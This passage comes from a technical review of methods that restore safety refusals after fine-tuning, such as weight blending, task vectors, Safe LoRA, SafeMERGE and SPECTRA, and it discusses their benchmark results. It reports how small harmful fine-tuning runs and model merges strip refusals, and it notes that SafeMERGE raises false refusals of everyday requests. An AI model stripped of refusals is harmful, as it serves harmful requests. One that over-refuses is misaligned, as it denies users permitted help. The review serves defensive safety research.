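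Peng and colleagues note that random directions miss the path of training, which lies within very few dimensions. To show that path, they used the line from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one, which is also the line a blend follows. During fine-tuning on harmful data, each epoch moved the model further from its starting point until it left the basin.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared equally large weight changes in random and trained directions. Random changes to Qwen2.5-7B produced a basin like the one Peng and colleagues found. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's AdvBench safety score intact when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. When they searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest step they tested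 destroyed every ability they measured.

Trained updates fell between these extremes:

- The direction towards an official version of the model, further trained on data similar to the original, behaved much like a random one.
- The direction from one epoch of Alpaca gave a narrower, sharper basin.
- In the direction from ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

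Chen and colleagues rescaled all the updates to the same length, so their curves show which directions are dangerous but not which α is safe for a given fine-tuned model. The safe range of α also depends on the length of the update. If the basin extends a distance w along an update of length ‖Δ‖, blended models keep refusing up to α = w/‖Δ‖. A short update in a dangerous direction can therefore allow a larger α than a long update in a less dangerous direction.

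Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measure how far a model can move in the alignment direction and in harmful directions before it stops being safe. They define the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned model minus those of its unaligned version, and obtain harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data.

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction | Ratio |
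|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin. They conclude that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly destroy safety, and they penalise such changes during training (an example of the subspace methods). Their measurements show only that harmful updates were nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. Almost any random change is also nearly perpendicular to it in a space with billions of dimensions, and models tolerate quite large random changes, so being perpendicular is not enough to make an update dangerous.

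Random changes can support a real guarantee, but for a different model. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of the basin limits the damage from any update, including the worst one, if the model is "smoothed". A smoothed score is the average over many random changes to the weights. Let p be the smoothed safety score, between 0 and 1, and σ the standard deviation of the random noise on each weight. The standard bound for Gaussian smoothing says that after an update of length ‖δ‖ the score is at least

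Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, an update of length 0.02 leaves a guaranteed score of about 0.63. For an update of length 0.1, the guaranteed score is practically zero, although in a model with 7 billion weights that is a change of only about a millionth per weight. The bound is valid, but a developer could rarely use it for a real fine-tuning run. It also doesn't cover the ordinary, unsmoothed model that the developer would release.

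Random tests are still useful for finding fragile models. If a model stops refusing after a small random change to its weights, training could probably cause the same failure with an even smaller change. Passing such a test gives much less assurance, because training does not change the weights in a random direction.

### Is the less safe parent a floor?

A blend is not guaranteed to be as safe as its safer parent, but it might always be at least as safe as the other one. Hu and colleagues claim this for blends of a raw pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version. They call the raw model the "Safety Floor" and describe any such blend as "inherently at least as safe". They argue that a blend adds no new risk because the raw model is already public.

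Linear margins would support the claim, because a weighted average of two margins is never below the smaller one. A blend would then refuse every request that both parents refuse. If the instruction-tuned model refused everything that the raw model refuses, no blend could answer more harmful requests than the raw model. But this depends on the linear assumption, and the paper's own measurements do not support the claim. The table gives the range of scores over nine blends, with the raw model's share falling from 90% to 10%.

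| Test and model | Raw model | Nine blends | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.2 to 58.2 | 86.4 |
| ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B (higher is safer) | 60.3 | 57.8 to 59.3 | 82.8 |
| WMDP, Gemma-3-12B (lower is safer) | 56.2 | 57.2 to 58.8 | 56.4 |
| WMDP, Qwen2.5-7B (lower is safer) | 60.8 | 60.7 to 62.5 | 58.4 |

Only the first row fits the claim. On toxicity, every Qwen blend did worse than the raw model. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, every Gemma blend did worse than both of the models it was made from, and six of the nine Qwen blends did worse than the raw model.

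The gaps below the supposed floor are at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise. But the WMDP results have a plausible cause. Hu and colleagues' main finding is that blends can be more accurate than both parents. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the best of these Gemma blends scored about 44%, against 42% for the raw model and 40% for the instruction-tuned one. A blend with more general knowledge may well have more hazardous knowledge too.

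Another weakness of the argument from availability is that raw models follow instructions poorly. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the raw Gemma scored 19%, while the blend with 90% instruction-tuned weights scored 76%. If such a blend stopped refusing harmful requests, it could be considerably more useful to someone making them than the raw model that anyone can download.

A developer repairing a fine-tuned model relies on a similar premise, that a blend inherits whatever safety its parents share. This does not always hold. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models that are safe on their own can merge into an unsafe one. The three ordinary pairs tested in the paper produced merged models about as safe as their parents, though the merged models' rates of harmful responses on AdvBench did not always fall between their parents'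 rates. Two Llama 2 models with rates of 3.1% and 8.1% produced a merged model with a rate of 1.9%. For Mistral, the parents' rates were 25.0% and 21.9%, and the merged model's was 24.0%. For Llama 3, the parents' rates were 1.0% and 1.9%, and the merged model's was 3.1%.

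## Safety vectors and blending only some layers or directions

A single coefficient α scales every part of a fine-tuning update equally. If α has to fall to 0.25 to restore refusals, the blend keeps only a quarter of each change that taught the model its task. In the toy update (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the first weight weakens refusals and the second carries the task skill, α = 0.25 leaves (0.15, 0.2, 0). Setting only the first entry to zero would instead give (0, 0.8, 0), which removes the change that weakens refusals without reducing the task skill.

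Nobody knows in advance which entries of a real update do which job, but gradients give a more general version of the same idea. Let g again be the gradient of the refusal margin, and let h be the gradient of the task score. To first order, fine-tuning changes the margin by g·Δ and the task score by h·Δ. Removing the part of Δ that lies along g gives

Δ′ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g

This new update has no first-order effect on the margin, and its effect on the task score is

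h·Δ′ = h·Δ − (g·Δ)(g·h) / ‖g‖²

If g and h are perpendicular, g·h is zero and the repair costs nothing. If the changes that help the task tend to weaken refusals, g·h is negative. A damaging update also has a negative g·Δ, so some of the task gain disappears along with the damage. The price of a repair therefore depends on the angle between g and h. (Each harmful request has its own g, so a single "safety direction" is a simplification.)

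Several methods are designed to exploit this by estimating a safety direction from the difference between two models' weights. Heterogeneous Model Averaging has the same aim but is coarser, using a separate blending ratio for each group of layers.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the arithmetic behind these methods. They call a fine-tuning update a task vector, τ, and edit a model by setting

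θ(new) = θ + λτ

A λ between 0 and 1 gives ordinary interpolation. A negative λ moves the model away from what fine-tuning taught. A user can also add vectors from several tasks.

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic internet comments, then subtracting the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model. The share of toxic outputs was 4.8% for the original model, 57% after fine-tuning, and 0.8% after the subtraction. The subtraction raised perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead gave worse results, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the vector's direction mattered. The experiment did not test the effect on refusals, because GPT-2 does not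 refuse requests.

In experiments with image models, the vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular unless the tasks were similar, such as reading digits in two kinds of image. Models made by adding two of these vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialist models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* says that addition assumes the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and warns that interactions between the combined parts can produce behaviour that a linear approximation does not predict.

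*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves some of this for nonlinear transformers, in a simplified setting where each task is a two-way classification based on one pattern. Its guarantee for adding task vectors covers tasks that are unrelated or aligned with each other. Restoring refusals after training on ordinary task data might count as adding an unrelated task. If the model was instead trained on examples of harmful compliance, the two tasks contradict each other, so the guarantee does not apply.

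### Safety as a vector

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", applies this to refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, add a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

θ(repaired) = θ₁ + γδ, where δ = θ(aligned) − θ(unaligned)

Bhardwaj and colleagues made the unaligned model by training the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. They could have used the pre-trained model, but δ would then also include everything else that post-training taught, such as following instructions. RESTA therefore needs a small harmful dataset and one extra training run, but the same vector can be reused for any model fine-tuned from that aligned model.

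The formula reduces to interpolation when the fine-tuning under repair is the same harmful training that produced the safety vector. In that case δ = −Δ, and the repaired weights are θ₀ + (1 − γ)Δ, which is a blend with α = 1 − γ. RESTA can preserve more of the task than interpolation only when the task update and the safety vector do not lie along the same line.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics, then added the safety vector with γ set to 0.5. They asked each model 550 harmful questions from their own collection, CatQA, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Adding the vector reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 33.6% to 13.2% in the LoRA-trained models and from 22.2% to 4.7% in the fully fine-tuned ones, compared with 2.2% for the original model. HarmfulQA is a better test, because the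 100 questions used to make the vector came from CatQA and HarmfulQA's topics do not overlap with CatQA's categories. On HarmfulQA, the share fell from 18.2% to 5.9% in the LoRA-trained models and from 10.6% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones.

The loss in task performance was small but uneven. After LoRA training, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, stayed at 26.4%. The score on a coding test fell from 15.9% to 14.6%. That drop is more than a quarter of what fine-tuning had gained, but the test is so short that it amounts to two problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried DARE, which sets a random 30% of the update's entries to zero and scales up the rest before adding the vector. This lowered the CatQA figure after LoRA training by only about one more point.

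MergeAlign is for specialist models that never had safety training. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start from a raw model θ and two models that other developers trained from it, a domain expert θ_d and an aligned model θ_a:

θ(merged) = θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ)

The method needs all three sets of weights but no data or training. The formula simplifies to θ_d + (θ_a − θ), so it adds a full-strength safety vector to the expert, using the raw model as the unaligned model. An equal average of the expert and the aligned model would halve both the safety vector and the expert's own vector, θ_d − θ.

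The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. "Safe" is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard judged safe when the model was given harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. "Domain" is the average score on five tests in the field. Slerp interpolates between whole models along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Model | Medicine: domain | Medicine: safe | Finance: domain | Finance: safe |
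|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 51.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Aligned | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Slerp | 62.2 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

On a harder set of prompts written by human testers, the medical expert model's share of safe responses rose from 29.7% to 98.3%. Some individual test scores changed much more than the domain averages. On ConvFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, the merged model scored 67.6 against the expert's 74.4, but higher scores on other finance tests offset the drop.

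Slerp may have been less safe than MergeAlign because MergeAlign keeps the alignment vector whole. This would also fit Thakkar and colleagues' finding that multiplying the vectors by less than 1 gave worse results. They suggest instead that Slerp was less safe because it changes all the parameters and not only the vectors. That seems less likely, because averaging two models that share a starting point is the same as averaging their vectors.

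MergeAlign also made a Qwen-2.5 coding model safer with little loss of coding skill, but it made the corresponding mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Adding two full-strength vectors moves the model further from the starting model than either of its parents, so the first-order argument for combining weights is weaker for this sum than for an average.

### Testing each layer against the alignment direction

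Safe LoRA leaves most layers of the fine-tuned model alone and corrects only those that look dangerous. For each weight matrix with an adapter, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned), using a company's released chat and raw models. They then form the matrix

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If ΔW is the adapter's update, the rule is to replace ΔW with CΔW whenever the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. The method needs only the two public models.

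Hsu and colleagues describe C as a fast substitute for a projection, which keeps the part of ΔW inside the space that V spans and drops the rest. But C also rescales the update. If V has singular values σ₁, σ₂, … (the factors by which it stretches its main directions), C multiplies the update's component along direction i by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F. For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If alignment changed each weight by about 0.01, the average factor is about 0.01. The cosine test ignores length, so it does not measure this shrinkage. Correcting a layer may therefore come close to setting α = 0 for that layer.

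When V is square and invertible, the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projection worked almost as well as the fast version, so either V was not invertible in their models or rounding errors affected the calculation.

Safe LoRA's results on purely harmful data look like a return to the starting model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 95.8%. Correcting every layer returned the rate to 3.0% and brought the MT-Bench score to 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. But that fine-tuning had lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.06, so there was little added skill to preserve.

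Dialogue summarisation is a better test because fine-tuning raised the score (word overlap with reference summaries) from 34% to about 50%. With 1,000 ordinary training examples, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 9.7% to 3.9%, and the summaries got no worse. With 100 harmful examples added, the rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8% and the score from 50.7% to 49.8%. Hsu and colleagues corrected only seven of Llama-2's layers, about 11% of those with adapters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35%, and on the mixed data its rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. These results suggest that correcting a few well-chosen layers can be enough, even if the correction mostly erases those layers' updates.

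SafeMERGE keeps the cosine test but changes the correction. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, train a second adapter, ΔW_s, on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. In each layer that fails the test they use

αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s

and they leave the other layers as they are. This requires the raw and aligned models plus a public safety dataset, from which they used between 100 and 2,500 examples. A developer has to train the safe adapter only once for each starting model.

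Djuhera and colleagues compared the methods on four models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, then the percentage of responses to DirectHarm's harmful requests that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. "Whole-model merge" is their version of the method Farn and colleagues used.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
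| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

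SafeMERGE has higher accuracy and fewer unsafe responses than the whole-model merge in every row. For Qwen-2.5, the whole-model merge lost half of the accuracy gain and was still less safe. Changing its coefficient α would probably improve one measure and worsen the other, so no value seems likely to match SafeMERGE on both.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because SafeMERGE used extra safety data. In three of the four rows, it made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, so the safe adapter must have added something new. Simply mixing safety examples into the task data also worked well, with unsafe rates between 7.5% and 13.7% on these models.

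When Djuhera and colleagues picked layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by cosine, Llama-3.1's accuracy dropped to 42.1% and its unsafe rate was 17.4%. This is reasonable evidence that direction is a better guide than distance for choosing layers, though correcting the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a stricter comparison.

A model can also become safer by refusing too much, a problem that tests of mathematical accuracy would not reveal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeMERGE raised the refusal rate on 1,000 everyday Alpaca instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points across five specialist models. The paper proposes a rival method, so its settings for SafeMERGE may not have been the best.

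### Does safety have directions of its own?

Editing only some directions makes the most sense if safety occupies a part of weight space that other skills hardly use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5, and concluded that it is false.

For each layer, they computed the alignment update V, as in Safe LoRA, and found its singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of V they account for. The matrix U_k holds the top k of these directions, and P_k = U_kU_kᵀ is a true projection onto the space they span, so it doesn't change the lengths of vectors already in that space. For a later update Δ, P_kΔ is the part along the main alignment directions and (I − P_k)Δ is the rest.

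They fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only P_kΔ. As controls they used random singular vectors of V and the singular vectors of a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by an average score from 1 to 5 on AdvBench, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the alignment directions than useful updates were. For both kinds of update, keeping the alignment directions preserved more of the effect than keeping random ones. For Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. The score was 2.61 when the top half of the alignment directions was kept and about 2.1 when a random half was kept. After mathematics training, accuracy in the same two cases was 26% and 25%. Ponkshe and colleagues read this as a sign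 that the directions matter for learning in general.

Safe LoRA moves updates towards the alignment directions, but in all five models, keeping those directions preserved more harm than keeping random ones. If Safe LoRA still works, that may be more because it shrinks the update than because of the direction it chooses.

A test on mixed data is closer to what a developer needs. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed alignment directions from the update to see whether this would remove the harmful behavior but keep the mathematical ability. The table shows accuracy and harmfulness for the aligned model, the model with half of those directions removed, and the model with the full update.

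| Model | Accuracy: aligned → half removed → full | Harmfulness: aligned → half removed → full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.25 → 0.37 | 2.80 → 3.05 → 3.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.25 → 0.30 | 1.74 → 2.15 → 3.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.52 or 0.55 → 0.60 | 1.55 → 1.79 → 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.65 → 0.73 | 1.47 → 1.69 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.75 → 0.81 | 1.30 → 1.60 → 1.96 |

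(For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper gives two different accuracies.)

Usefulness and harmfulness fell together in every model. The two Llama models lost about half of their accuracy gain and around two thirds of the added harm, but removing random directions worked about as well for them. For the three Qwen models, removing random directions left less harm at nearly the same accuracy, so targeting the alignment directions had no benefit over choosing directions at random.

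Restricting the projection to a single layer did not separate the two effects either, in any of the ten layers tested in the smallest Qwen model. General knowledge scores stayed steady throughout, and refusals of harmless questions stayed rare, so neither a general loss of ability nor overcaution explains the results.

Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety. They compared the main directions of pairs of updates with the measure

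overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ hold the k₁ and k₂ main directions of the two updates. It is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. If alignment and harmful training changed a shared "safety" region in opposite ways, those two should overlap most. Instead, the largest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training.

That result is weaker evidence than the projection tests. The mathematics and harmful runs started from the same aligned weights and used the same training recipe, so some of the overlap may come from the recipe. Companies had produced the alignment updates separately and on a far larger scale. The researchers also repeated their tests with models they had trained only for safety, but that training achieved little. Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after it, compared with 4.27 for the raw model and 1.74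 for Meta's aligned one.

### What the repair methods actually need

The best argument against Ponkshe and colleagues is that several methods restore refusals with little loss of task performance. LoRA training raised the rate of unsafe responses on CatQA by 31 percentage points, and RESTA removed 20 of those points. SafeMERGE beat whole-model merging on both safety and task performance. These results should be impossible if safety and task skill were inseparable.

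The two findings are compatible, because a repair needs much less than a separate safety region. Take the gradients g and h again and remove from g the part that lies along h:

v = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

Moving the weights along v leaves the task score unchanged to first order and raises the refusal margin by 1 − cos² times as much as a step along g would, where cos is the cosine of the angle between g and h. Even when g and h overlap considerably, with a cosine of −0.6, 64% of the effect remains. Such a direction exists unless g and h are exactly parallel.

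Finding the safety direction is the harder problem. Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from weight differences without measuring how each direction affects refusals, and the difference between a raw and an aligned model mixes safety with everything else the model learned in post-training. RESTA and SafeMERGE use harmful questions or safe responses to find a more specific direction, and they add that direction instead of filtering the update. Djuhera and colleagues found that Safe LoRA, which uses no safety data, left more unsafe responses than SafeMERGE in all four models they compared. A developer also has many abilities to protect, each with its own h. The extra false refusals after SafeMERGE suggest that adding a direction can preserve mathematical ability and still damage the ability to answer harmless requests.

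The reported gains are also hard to compare between papers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the experiments on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, a related training method, trained different layers and used different adapter ranks, learning rates, harmful questions and judges.

### Methods from 2026

SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, looks for the safety direction in a model's activations, the vectors it computes while reading a prompt. They average the activations of the aligned model over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference as a refusal direction r. They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

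W′ = W + κ r rᵀΠW

where κ sets the strength and Π projects onto the directions in which the layer's output is largest on harmful prompts. If the layer's old output for some input was z, the new one is

z′ = z + κ(r·Πz) r

The edit therefore pushes the output towards refusal in proportion to the refusal signal already present, and would have nothing to amplify if fine-tuning had erased that signal completely. SPECTRA needs the aligned model and sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but no further training.

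Chhabra and colleagues applied it to public versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B that other developers had specialised in medicine, law or finance. The attack success rate on harmful requests from each model's own field fell in all five cases, from 71.8% to 7.0% for the finance version of Gemma but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for the finance version of Llama. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that breaks refusals, fell from 66% to 1% for the finance Gemma but only from 66% to 43% for the legal Llama. False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points. The finance Gemma's large safety gain came with a drop from 91% to 86% on a reading test. The strength and number of directions had to be chosen separately for each model.

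In SPECTRA, the aligned model's refusal direction still worked after fine-tuning. Adding it to the full weight matrices of the medical Llama cut the success rate of GCG from 31% to 4%, while the direction extracted from the fine-tuned model itself cut it only to 25%. This counts against Ponkshe and colleagues, who accept that such directions can control refusals within a given model but doubt that they survive further training. However, the refusal signal in the edited layer had weakened by about a quarter, and almost all of that loss came from earlier layers. The damage was therefore spread out, much as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect.

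WSR-Tune, from *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), changes the coordinates of the weights because safety is spread across the ordinary ones. The method runs harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model and collects the inputs H to each layer. It factors HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are the main directions of those inputs, and rewrites the layer's weights W as WU. It then freezes the rewritten weights to which refusals are most sensitive and fine-tunes the rest. The method requires safety examples and must be applied during training, so it cannot repair a model that has already been fine-tuned.

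In a test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, scores were averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, with lower scores being safer. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.8. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the weights in the original coordinates gave 34.0, and freezing 50% gave 18.4. In the new coordinates, freezing 10% gave 14.7. A suitable change of coordinates can evidently concentrate what matters for refusals into fewer weights, but the frozen weights may still include some that the new task could have used.

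## Ordinary task data: how much safety blending recovers

Most fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful, so the loss of refusals is accidental, and developers would like to reverse it with little effort. Farn and colleagues, who wanted a method that works without safety data, tested plain interpolation for this purpose more directly than anyone else.

### The direct test

They fine-tuned three main models on four ordinary tasks using LoRA, with three random seeds, then blended each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from. To measure safety, they gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench and from HEx-PHI, the list that Qi and colleagues wrote for their experiments. They scored the answers with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful responses and refusals.

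The comparison included weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step. When a developer trains only a LoRA adapter, weight decay shrinks the update, which pulls the model back towards its original weights much as blending does. Neither method needs safety data, so both are reasonable alternatives to blending.

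Farn and colleagues conclude that blending reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task. The first version of their paper reports a reduction in attack success rate of up to 30%, so most combinations of model and task gained less. Blending also recovered some of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had weakened. This makes sense, because interpolation moves the model back towards everything it learned in post-training, not just its refusals.

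They also tried other merging rules, including SLERP and DARE. SLERP's arc is unlikely to help much here because it stays so close to the straight line. If the update is 1% as long as the weight vector, the angle between the two models is at most about 0.01 radians, and the two paths are only about 0.1% of the update's length apart at the halfway point. DARE randomly drops parts of the update and rescales the rest, which leaves the update unchanged on average, so α still largely determines the result.

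The test covered only harmless fine-tuning data, models with at most 9 billion parameters, and plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. The researchers chose α by task performance on validation data. They did not tune it on the harmful requests, which could have inflated the safety results. A developer willing to accept worse task performance could probably have made the models safer by choosing a different α.

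### Other tests of merging on harmless data

Djuhera and colleagues ran their own version of this method as a baseline for SafeMERGE, so their results are a partial replication by researchers with no stake in the method's success. They fine-tuned four models on grade-school mathematics. The table restates their results as the share of the task gain that the blend kept and the share of the added unsafe responses that it removed.

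| Model | Task gain kept | Added unsafe responses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2 of 4.7 points (68%) | 18.3 of 22.8 points (80%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 of 4.4 points (75%) | 14.8 of 17.0 points (87%) |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 10.9 of 11.7 points (93%) | 7.9 of 7.1 points (111%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.1 of 22.4 points (50%) | 4.4 of 7.9 points (56%) |

Sending a random share α of requests to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the original would keep a share α of the gain and remove a share 1 − α of the damage, so the two percentages would always add up to 100. For the four blends they add up to 148, 162, 204 and 105, so three clearly beat random routing and the fourth barely does. Qwen-2.5 had gained the most from fine-tuning, which may explain why its blend lost so much of that gain, but Qwen-2 had also gained a good deal and its blend kept nearly all of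 it.

Kim and colleagues' test of an equal blend on Llama-2-7B-Chat supports the same conclusion, but results are more mixed for a different merging rule. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. They trained the base Llama-2-7B model for safety on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. One of the remedies they tested was MagMax, a merging method from research on forgetting.

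For every weight, MagMax compares the change from safety training (a) with the total change after the task training that followed (a + b), both measured from the raw model. It keeps whichever is larger in size, multiplies it by a common factor and adds it to the raw weight. Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.4. If task training then lowered it by 0.3, the total change is 0.1, so MagMax keeps the 0.4. If task training raised it by another 0.3, MagMax keeps the total of 0.7. The rule therefore undoes task changes that partly reverse the safety training and keeps those that push further in the same direction. But it also keeps the strongest reversals. If task training lowered the weight by 0.9, the total would be −0.5, which is larger in size than 0.4, so MagMax would keep it.

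The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three lists of harmful requests and judged by Llama Guard, followed by the task score.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
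| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |

MagMax removed at least three quarters of the harmful answers after training on mathematics or code, but the coding model lost almost a third of its score. The two methods at the bottom, A-GEM and Dark Experience Replay, did much better with a small store of safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data. A-GEM uses these examples to correct training steps, while Dark Experience Replay trains the model to reproduce the aligned model's token scores on them.

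Learning without Forgetting is more comparable to blending, because it needs no safety data during fine-tuning. It penalises the model when its internal representations of the task examples drift from those of the aligned model. It was safer than MagMax on all three tasks and kept more of the skill on two of them. Alssum and colleagues suggest that selecting or interpolating weights after training may not be the best way to balance safety against task performance, but they tested only MagMax, so the evidence against plain interpolation is indirect. A developer who has already finished fine-tuning would also have to train again to use any of the other three methods.

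### How much damage there is to repair

The amount of safety a blend needs to recover varies greatly. Seth and colleagues measured it as part of SafeTune, a software library that detects and repairs lost refusals, using one fixed recipe with a single pass through the data. The table gives each starting model's refusal rate, averaged over seven benchmarks, and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

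| Model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

How much safety a model loses depends on both the model and the subject of the training data. Code training barely affected Qwen3-4B's safety but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Training on Dolly substantially reduced every model's safety.

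Mathematics data may look safe in this table more because of the training settings than because of the subject. Alssum and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 66% after fine-tuning on mathematics data, and *RefusalGuard* also reports a substantial loss of safety. Seth and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for one epoch, while Alssum and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for three, on a model with much less safety training than a commercial one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier finding that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to damage safety the most.

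Training length also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed early losses of safety that generally shrank in later epochs, and task accuracy was usually highest at the end. Stopping after one epoch may therefore leave a model near its least safe point. A developer who trains until the task score stops rising could have less safety to recover than the SafeTune table suggests.

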